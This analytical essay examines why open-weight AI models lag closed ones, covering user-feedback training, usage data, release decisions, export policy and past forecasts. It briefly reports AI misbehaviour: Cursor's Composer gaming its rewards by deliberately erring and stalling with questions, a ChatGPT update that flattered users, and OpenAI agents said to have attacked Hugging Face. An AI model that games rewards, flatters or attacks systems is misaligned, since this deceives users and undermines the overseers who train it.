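Labs train on four main kinds of private data, and a rival can replace some of them much more easily than others.

| Kind of data | Who has it | How it enters training | What a rival can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed or purchased text | Publishers and forums, and the labs that pay them | Mostly pre-training | The same licence, or public text |
| Expert-written examples | Data companies and their customers | Fine-tuning, and tasks for RL | The same data later, or tasks written by a model |
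| Records of use | Whoever runs the service | Realistic tasks and examples for later models | Its own users, public code, synthetic tasks |
| Live feedback | Whoever runs the product and can update the model | Scores for RL | Only a product with users of its own |

Licensed text is the weakest barrier because its owner can sell it more than once. Reddit, for example, licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024. Expert-written examples can hold rivals back for longer, and Lambert thinks training data is becoming more private as labs move from coding to accounting, law and healthcare. But the delay is probably only months where rivals can buy the same datasets later.

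Usage logs show what people ask for, where the model gets stuck and how users correct it. A lab can turn these logs into training tasks for later models. Live feedback is the hardest to replace. The lab uses people's responses to its model's answers as rewards for reinforcement learning, so it needs both users and control over the model they are using.

### The flywheel argument

The argument that closed labs will keep their lead depends on a feedback loop, which businesses call a flywheel. The best model attracts users with the hardest tasks. The lab learns from their corrections and complaints where the model fails, and it trains the next model on those failures. The better model then attracts more of these users.

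An open developer gets less data and feedback from users even when its model is popular, because people who run the model on their own hardware don't have to send any data back, and many others use it through outside hosting companies.

This loop is why Lambert thinks closed labs can dominate through their access to real users. In his April 2026 post on Interconnects, he suggested they could "potentially" run RL directly on feedback from tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but he gave no figures for what they had gained.

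In a June post on Interconnects, he added that people who rely on coding agents will keep paying for the best one. Closed labs can also design the model, its tools and the servers together, while an open model has to work in many companies' systems. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, expects people to keep choosing closed models for important skilled work, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, but he thinks the closed labs' competitive advantage is shrinking. If both are right about skilled work, closed labs will see most of the hard tasks even if open models handle more work in total.

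A permanent benefit from feedback would lengthen the lag only once if the benefit stayed the same size. If feedback helped a closed lab as much as doubling its compute, for example, it would add about two and a half months. The lag would keep growing only if feedback helped more with each new model, as it would under the flywheel argument.

However, closed labs may never get to train on much of the hardest work people do with their models. When Anthropic began training on consumers' chats and coding sessions in 2025, it let them opt out, and it excluded business customers and API users. Outsiders don't know how many consumers opted out. The business exclusion probably covers many of the professionals whose tasks matter most to the argument that user data gives closed labs a lasting lead.

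### What Cursor gained from its users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published unusually detailed figures on training with live feedback. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, then:

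expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when it has a better than 25% chance of being right for the user.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions, which makes the product better, but this doesn't show that the new model could write any code that the old one couldn't.

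Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, its coding agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version.
2. It converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights.
3. It runs a set of tests to check that the new version is no worse.
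4. It releases the new version to users and starts again.

The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new method, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error.

A single 3% cut in complaints is small, but if Cursor could repeat it every month, complaints would fall by about a third in a year, which would begin to look like a flywheel. One set of results can't show whether the gains would continue.

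Cursor chose this method because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Live feedback should therefore help models most in judging what users want, such as what a vague request means or how much code to change. Most benchmarks barely test these skills, so feedback could contribute to the robustness Lambert sees in closed models without raising their scores much.

A model can also easily exploit users' responses. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making such errors on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

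In April 2025, OpenAI released an updated ChatGPT model after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said the ratings had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

### Why more users may help only up to a point

A huge user base is most valuable for rare tasks, because even a fairly small product can collect enough feedback on common ones. Suppose people keep about half of a model's edits, and a company wants to know whether a new version raises that share by one percentage point. It needs about 20,000 user responses to each version for that difference to be twice the typical random error. For the same precision on a kind of task that makes up one in 10,000 requests, it needs about 200 million requests for each version.

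Longer tasks could also favour the largest products, because each user would give feedback less often. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone checks the result. Each piece of feedback would be more informative, though, because it would concern a finished piece of work.

This kind of feedback goes out of date quickly. The training method used for Tab needs user responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to collect new ones after each update. Old records can still supply practice tasks, but for live training, a closed lab's years of records are worth less than new feedback from its current users.

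The users who give closed labs feedback may leave. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, Vercel found that a typical model's use on its gateway peaks within four weeks of release and has a half-life of about six weeks. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* reports that six in ten of the teams that switched models moved to a different lab. Clubic warns that Vercel's gateway exists partly to make switching easy, so its customers are probably less loyal than most. Someone who has built daily work around Claude Code may be much slower to switch.

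### Feedback for models built on open weights

Companies that build on open models can run the same loop. Rush confirms in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued pre-training the model with an emphasis on code, then applied large-scale RL in conditions that closely matched its real product. Moonshot said in a statement reposted by Willison (2026) that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes the strategy as getting a useful model to users quickly, then specialising it around how they work.

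Composer 2.5, built on the same base, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. User feedback can't explain all of this performance, since Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

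Cursor's success shows that a company doesn't have to be a closed frontier lab to learn from users. But it does little to help open-weight models catch up, because Composer, though built on an open model, is itself closed and available only through Cursor's products. Unless Cursor shares its data or Composer's weights, Moonshot can't use what Cursor learns from its customers.

### Who has the users

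Public usage figures come mostly from routers such as OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, which connect developers to many companies' models.

| Period | Router | Open models' share of tokens | Closed models' share of revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | not given | 96% |
| Early June 2026 | OpenRouter | 69% | not given |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 91% |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 86% |
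| September 2026 | Vercel | over 71% | about 77% |

The OpenRouter figures come from Tom's Hardware, which cites the Linux Foundation for the revenue share, and from Tunguz, who counted only traffic on models he could name. The Vercel figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for July, TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* for August, and Banyan Hill for September.

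One router is a poor sample of the market. Open models had 69% of tokens on OpenRouter in early June but 29% on Vercel that month. Part of that difference may come from Vercel's method, which counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open developers. Vercel also values all usage at list prices, so it doesn't account for discounts.

Neither router's data includes customers who buy directly from a lab. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* points out that OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter, probably because most people use its models through its own services. The subscriptions that matter most to Lambert's argument, Claude Code and Codex, also bypass the routers.

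The 96% revenue share is also old. Journal du Net found that OpenRouter's monthly traffic grew about 18-fold between September 2025 and August 2026, so the share comes from a much smaller market with different leading models. More recently, Chinese models, some of which are closed, handled 53% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

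Spending may be a better guide than token counts to which labs get the hard tasks. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens that coding agents used on Vercel, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the money. That fits the flywheel argument, because customers were paying extra for Claude on some of their work.

Open developers have started to win long agent tasks. By the end of July, requests to Kimi K3 were as large as those to Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that customers were giving it such tasks. Anthropic's share of all spending on Vercel was 64% in August and about 32% in Vercel's November index. If the two figures are comparable, a large lead among paying users can shrink within months.

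None of these shares measures how much a lab learns. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, work sent to Claude through an API shouldn't become training data, however much customers pay for it.

### Better products or better models

The published gains show that live feedback improves products, but not that it gives closed labs a lasting lead in capability. Open models have stayed closest to closed ones in coding, at least on public tests. Yet coding is where feedback should improve closed models fastest, since coding agents have many paying users and produce a lot of feedback.

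Public tests may miss the benefit, because they rarely include vague requests or users who change their minds. One paper, which compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, speculates that the gap is even larger in real work than on private benchmarks, partly because closed labs get more feedback from customers.

We lack a measurement of how much less capable a model is when its developer trains it without private user data. To measure this, a lab could train two copies of the same base model with equal compute, using usage records and live feedback for only one. It could then test both in its own product and on private tasks from other companies' customers.

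An advantage only on the lab's own product would mean that feedback had mostly fitted the model to that product. If the advantage carried over to other companies' tasks and grew when the lab repeated the experiment with its next model, user feedback would be producing a general advantage that compounds. The lab would also need to check how much of the advantage a rival could copy by training on the better model's outputs.

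Cursor is well placed to run the first part of this experiment because Composer starts from Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers could give Kimi K2.5 similar training without Cursor's user data and compare the results, although they would have to guess at parts of the training method. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could run the test on Claude and GPT, and they would have a weaker case to investors if it showed that user data adds little.

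## Which developers will keep releasing their best weights

The size of the gap also depends on whether developers publish the models they train. At any time, only a handful of developers have a model good enough to set the open frontier. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho thinks their choices are probably even harder to predict than compute, because companies keep changing their minds.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on a few developers. In Raschka's readings for 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days, based on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese models, it would have been 177 days, based on Amazon's Ergo. Three days earlier, when Amazon had not yet released Ergo, the lag without Chinese models would probably have been even longer.

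Six months is a rough figure. Raschka compares only the Chinese and American leaders, so a strong European model such as Mistral Large 4 could shorten the figure. American developers also learn from Chinese releases, as Thinking Machines did from Kimi K2.5. Without those releases, American developers might be further behind, but they might also publish more, since some see a shortage of American open models as an opportunity. Ron Diamant, a vice-president in Amazon's chips division, gave that as the reason for Ergo in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026).

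Until recently, forecasters could count on Chinese developers to release their weights. In RedMonk's survey *Open and Closed* (May 2026), all 17 Chinese models were open, while 64% of the 42 American models were closed.

### Why companies publish their weights

A company that gives away an expensive model has to earn the money back somewhere else. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model".

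Some companies release open-weight models to help sell chips and cloud services. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models to sell more hardware, and Alibaba and Google use their open models to bring customers to their clouds. Amazon does both with Ergo. Anyone can download the model for free, but Amazon also sells access to it through its Bedrock service, where it runs on Amazon's own Trainium3 chips. When Ergo came out, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said that people were "sleeping on" its chip business.

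Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, had sounded sceptical a year earlier, pointing out that open-weight models are costly to develop and often offer no obvious way to recover the expense. RedMonk sums up his position as "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

A free model limits what rivals can charge for theirs. Giving up revenue from a model is easier for a company that makes its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg has argued that a small number of companies shouldn't control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. That position also suits Meta's commercial interests, since it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

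Open weights also attract developers. theCUBE Research cites reports of more than 151,000 repositories derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, about 2.6 times Meta's total, with some 200 more added each day in the first seven months of 2026. Some customers also want a model they can run without sending their data to anyone. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Amazon is promoting Ergo as a way to protect "context exhaust", the prompts, code and data that an outside AI provider could learn from.

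Governments also encourage open releases. America's AI Action Plan calls open models strategically valuable, partly because they help a country's technology spread abroad, according to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*. China helps pay for open models, including through an $8 billion national AI fund.

### Why they stop

Developers of open models earn little from their use. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's finding that open models had 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. RedMonk suspects these uncertain economics explain some of the moves back to closed licences. A lab that ran short of funding would have even more reason to charge for its best model. Some American companies also hold back weights because they fear rivals will distil their models.

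Open developers may become less willing to release their best weights as they approach the frontier, because they would give up more revenue. A lab that is six months behind loses little, since customers who want the best model would have gone to a closed lab anyway, but one that catches up could charge frontier prices if it kept its weights closed.

Two American examples fit this pattern. The gpt-oss models that OpenAI published in August 2025 were a tier below the frontier. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark only after launching a better model. Meta is keeping that model, Muse Wonder, closed. Amazon's Ergo doesn't fit as well, because it was Amazon's best model and its weights were published at once, but Amazon had no leading closed model to protect.

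### Companies that changed their minds

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, then published it nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and published no other language model's weights until gpt-oss.

Meta has reversed itself more often in less time. It released Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, waited 96 days after the announcement to release Llama 3.1, and never released Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, after judging it "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model distilled from Spark. CNA reports that Meta released Glimmer that month, but RedMonk wrote on 3 September as if the weights had not yet been released. On 15 October, Meta published an 816-billion-parameter model under the title *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).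 Ergo overtook it within seven weeks.

Baidu had been committed to closed models, but after the success of DeepSeek-R1 it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and named DeepSeek as a reason.

Alibaba now seems to be becoming less open, at least with its largest models. In the summer of 2026 it published a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence, but it restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled a new Qwen flagship in November without releasing any weights. Chinese developers often publish weights a little after launch, so Alibaba may still release them.

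Moonshot has kept publishing its flagship models but has tightened their licence terms. Kimi K3's licence was more restrictive than K2's. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. According to Metro Libre, it also requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

These decisions affect the lag in different ways:

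| What the developer publishes | Example | Effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| The full model on launch day | Amazon Ergo | None |
| The full model later | Kimi K3.1 Pro, after 12 days | Adds the delay |
| The full model under a restrictive licence | Qwen 3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | None, though fewer companies can sell it |
| Only a smaller model | Muse Glimmer, before October | Adds the time by which the smaller model trails the full one |

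Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind closed models when Moonshot first sold access to it, and 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights 12 days later. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days between selling access and releasing the weights, while American developers have often waited 100 days or more. A 100-day wait would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro five months behind when its weights were released, although the model would have been just as good.

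### What Washington might do

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a US government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, officials were considering procurement restrictions and security warnings for Chinese AI instead of an outright ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

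The threat grew later that month during the dispute over Kimi K3, when Bessent and Kratsios floated imposing sanctions and barring American companies from using Chinese models, according to RedMonk.

The technology industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted on Microsoft's website. Its signatories argue that open models increase competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier and help defend against cyberattacks. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers get compute. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicised the letter, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. OpenAI and Google joined a day late, and Anthropic did not sign.

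Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that depend on open models, while Anthropic competes with those models. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate.

The administration has not carried out the threat. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had blacklisted no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, and describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models. In November, officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* calls an attempt to discourage use without new restrictions. Two Republican committee chairs have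 also opened an investigation and written to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash.

A ban on American use of Chinese models would not change the lag directly, because people elsewhere could still download them. But Chinese developers would lose American customers, and attracting customers is one of their reasons to publish.

Limits on computing power could affect the lag more directly. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately, while VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, and officials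 will decide case by case.

Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was behind schedule, and one source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the performance gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term. American labs are also restricting access to their models' outputs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both sets of restrictions as a threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

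### What Beijing might do

China's government both promotes open models and worries about losing control of them. In early July it discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at a conference in Shanghai. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

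In October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports three technical thresholds for models:

- at least 10²⁶ calculations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is over the size limit. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through an API, so a developer could avoid the export rules by keeping its best weights private and selling access instead.

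Reports differ on how many models the rules would cover. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, they would apply to a very large or highly ranked model only if its developer had also trained it on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Shivam instead treats the data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control. The government also promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. With a narrow definition and automatic licences, the rules might only add some paperwork for Moonshot, but a broad definition could stop it from publishing its next flagship.

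The consultation on the draft rules ended on 15 November, and they were still a proposal on 17 November. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro while the consultation was open, so the draft had not yet stopped large releases. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, not a decision to do so.

### The safety argument for limits

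Even the July letter's signatories accept that a developer loses control of its weights once they are public, and that modified versions are hard to trace. This risk becomes more serious as open models approach the cyber capabilities that closed labs consider too dangerous to release.

Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release for that reason since April 2026. At the lag AISI measured on cyber tasks in July, an open model would match it between August and November, if open developers could repeat such a large jump. Attackers already use less capable models. In October, CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

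Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to get help from leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM instead. A ban on open models would take this option away from defenders, while attackers could keep the copies they already have.

Several developers have looked for a compromise. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, and Tencent did the same with Hy4. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because users can modify open-weight models, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*.

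These measures may not work for long, because anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. The same problem could arise in biology, where Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' abilities to reach a harmful threshold soon.

### Three paths to 2028

If a leading closed lab published the weights of its best models on launch day, the lag between open and closed models would fall to zero. State of AI predicts that a major lab will return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the American government. OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter, but it does not commit them to publish anything, and publishing their best models would mean giving away products they can charge for.

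A lab might more plausibly publish each flagship once it had a better one to sell, as Meta has done with Muse Spark. But on 3 December, an open-weight Claude Fable 5.1 would have been 93 days behind, the same lag as Kimi K3.1 Pro. To shorten that lag, a lab would have to publish models less than three months old.

A rich company without a leading closed model may be more willing to release its best weights. Amazon built Ergo in only about six months, and Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that the company plans to train larger models. But Amazon would have to cut its lag at release by nearly two-thirds just to match Kimi K3.1 Pro.

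The present pattern could also continue, with Chinese developers publishing their flagships within about two weeks and American companies publishing models that are further behind. If Chinese developers also kept releasing equally good models as often as they do now, the lag on public indices would stay at three or four months.

Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model was just as close to the frontier. Suppose that Moonshot alone set the open frontier and that each of its flagships was 64 days behind at release:

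| Time between flagships | Lowest lag | Highest lag | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 14 months | 8 months |

Other developers' releases would partly fill the gaps between Moonshot's. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's chips. The new American rule might therefore change which Chinese developer leads without stopping all of them.

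Finally, Chinese developers could stop publishing their flagship models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, so the lag would grow gradually until a better open model came out. Without one, it would reach Ergo's present 177 days in late February 2027. After that, the lag would depend on American and European developers. If one of them released a model every six months, and each model was about six months behind, like Ergo, the lag would vary between six months and a year.

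Chinese developers might also withhold the weights of only their largest models. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, far above the proposed limit of two trillion. If it released only smaller versions, how far open models lag would depend on how well those versions performed.

The present pattern looks most likely for 2027, because Moonshot published its flagship despite China's draft rules and Washington has not banned Chinese models. By 2028, there is a serious possibility that Chinese developers will stop releasing the weights of their flagships. Alibaba has already launched one without weights, and the draft rules would make selling access easier than publishing. The lag between open and closed models could then double, even if open developers get no worse at training models.

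## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have disagreed about the gap since the spring of 2023. That April, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, warned in an internal memo that open developers were outpacing both Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named Sernau as its author. Within weeks, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) concluded nearly the opposite in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

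Most forecasts from 2024 favoured closed labs. In a ChinaTalk interview, *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcast's co-host Shawn Wang said closed labs were pulling away. A commentary in Fortune (2024) predicted that user data would decide the contest. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, expected secret algorithms to decide it. But in a November 2024 report covered by TIME, Epoch AI expected the gap to shrink. In June 2026, Dborin extended a trend line to the exact day the lag would reach zero.

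| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau | April 2023 | Open models will eventually eclipse OpenAI's | None | Not so far |
| Gudibande and colleagues | May 2023 | Imitating a model copies its style but little of its ability | None | Right about the models of 2023, less so since |
| Wang | Early 2024 | Closed models are well ahead and the gap is widening | None | Out of date within months |
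| Fortune commentary | April 2024 | Companies with user data will pull ahead of everyone else | End of 2024 | Mostly wrong |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Open and closed models will diverge far more | "Next couple years" | Wrong on public benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | November 2024 | The lag of about a year will shrink | Depended on Llama 4 | Right, but not because of Llama 4 |
| Dborin's trend line | June 2026 | The lag will reach zero | 3 December 2026 | 93 days on a related index |

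### Cheap copies of ChatGPT

Sernau thought open developers were catching up because fine-tuning had become cheap. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and within weeks volunteers were turning it into chatbots for $100 to $300 each. Many used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, the smallest LoRA correction is the product of a column and a row of 4,096 numbers each, so only 8,192 numbers need training. Developers can also add new corrections on top of earlier ones. Sernau expected small models, through many quick improvements, to overtake a giant model that a company has to retrain from scratch.

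His evidence that the gap had nearly closed came largely from asking people which model's answers they preferred. In more than half of comparisons, users either preferred Koala, a 13-billion-parameter model from Berkeley, to ChatGPT or had no preference. Another open model, from the Open Assistant project, won 48.3% of the votes against ChatGPT's 51.7%.

Gudibande and colleagues showed why such votes were misleading. Training an open model on a closed model's answers improved its style and its ability to follow instructions, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The researchers concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a powerful base model.

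Results over the next year supported them. Llama-2-70B, five times the size of Koala, scored barely half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, which have right and wrong answers. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024. It was not a $100 fine-tune but a giant model that Meta trained from scratch, an approach Sernau had called "the hard path". Epoch AI puts its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, compared with a rough estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

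Sernau also called Meta the one clear winner, because volunteers were improving its model for free. Fortune (2026) reports that Llama gave Meta influence over the industry, but that rivals earned more revenue by selling access to their models. By April 2026, Meta was launching its flagship as a closed model.

The imitation result also holds less well now. DeepSeek's small models improved a great deal when trained on R1's outputs, in mathematics as well as in style. Gudibande and colleagues had partly allowed for this, since they thought a lab with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's behaviour. By 2025 several open developers had good base models.

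### The expected divergence

Wang had good reason for his claim when he made it. ChinaTalk published the interview on 12 August 2024 but apparently recorded it before Llama 3 came out that April, since the speakers discuss the model as a future release. Wang said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4, and that OpenAI had already improved on it with GPT-4 Turbo. His description of the gap was out of date by the time the interview appeared, because DeepSeek-V2 had tied with GPT-4 on the ECI in May and Llama 3.1 405B had come out three weeks before publication.

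Part of the widening that Wang saw was just time passing without an open model that matched GPT-4, and it stopped as soon as one did. His co-host, Alessio Fanelli, expected open developers to do best with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but Meta's next flagship had 405 billion and Moonshot's latest has 2.8 trillion.

The Fortune commentary predicted that in less than a year, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta would benefit from owning the products where people use AI, and companies such as Mistral would be left "out in the cold". OpenAI pulled ahead that September with o1, but DeepSeek then reproduced much of o1's ability using mathematics and programming problems that a program could check, which suggests that this ability didn't depend on user data. Meta fell behind despite having more users than almost any other company. In December, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues'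 tests, close to the 95.5 scored by GPT-4o, which was released seven months earlier.

Aschenbrenner made the most detailed case that the gap would widen. He argued that labs were running out of internet text to train on and would need new methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, so whoever found these methods could keep them secret. He thought the advantage might be equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much compute.

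Edison (2026), in a two-year scorecard of the essay, summarises Aschenbrenner's growth assumptions as half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms, which together multiply effective compute by ten each year. Under the lag formula, a tenfold advantage would then put open developers one year behind, and a hundredfold advantage two years.

The measured lags are shorter. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months for early 2026. At tenfold annual growth, that is an advantage of only about 2.2-fold. The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is an advantage of about five- to sevenfold, which includes the effect of closed labs' extra compute as well as their secrets.

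Aschenbrenner was right about what the breakthrough would be. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own errors, and OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. But DeepSeek had its own version within about four months and published how it worked.

Edison grades Aschenbrenner's forecast "Wrong", in a post written with substantial help from an AI model. But Edison describes the forecast as saying that open source "fades", while Aschenbrenner made the weaker claim that it would have "a much harder time competing". A narrower reading, that the very best model stays closed, is still true. One commenter called the forecast a miss but not a clear one, because open models remain well behind and investors evidently think closed labs have an advantage worth paying for.

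### One model, six different lags

TIME quoted Ben Cottier, who led Epoch AI's November 2024 report, as saying that open-weight models were about one year behind closed ones. The report predicted that the lag would shrink if Meta released Llama 4 openly. Meta never released the largest version of Llama 4, but the lag shrank anyway when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

Much of the apparent fall in the lag came from a change of method. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. That average includes the period for which it had earlier reported a lag of about a year.

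Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the method matters. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tested it on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Two questions on the prediction market Manifold also led to estimates for the same model. One is a copy of a 2024 question by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, and the other is *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*

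| Source | Compared with | Lag of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | First closed model with the same index score | 71 days |
| Commenter on Manifold | GPT-4 Turbo | about 8 months |
| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | GPT-4, June 2023 version | over a year |
| TIME | GPT-4, first version | about 16 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 17 months |
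| Carlini's question on Manifold | GPT-4 | about 24 months |

The shortest figure is exactly the time between the releases of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Epoch AI gives Llama 51%, GPT-4o 49% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 33%. Llama was therefore well ahead of GPT-4, so measuring its lag from GPT-4's release makes it look further behind than it was. DeepSeek-V2 had already passed GPT-4 in May, scoring 42%.

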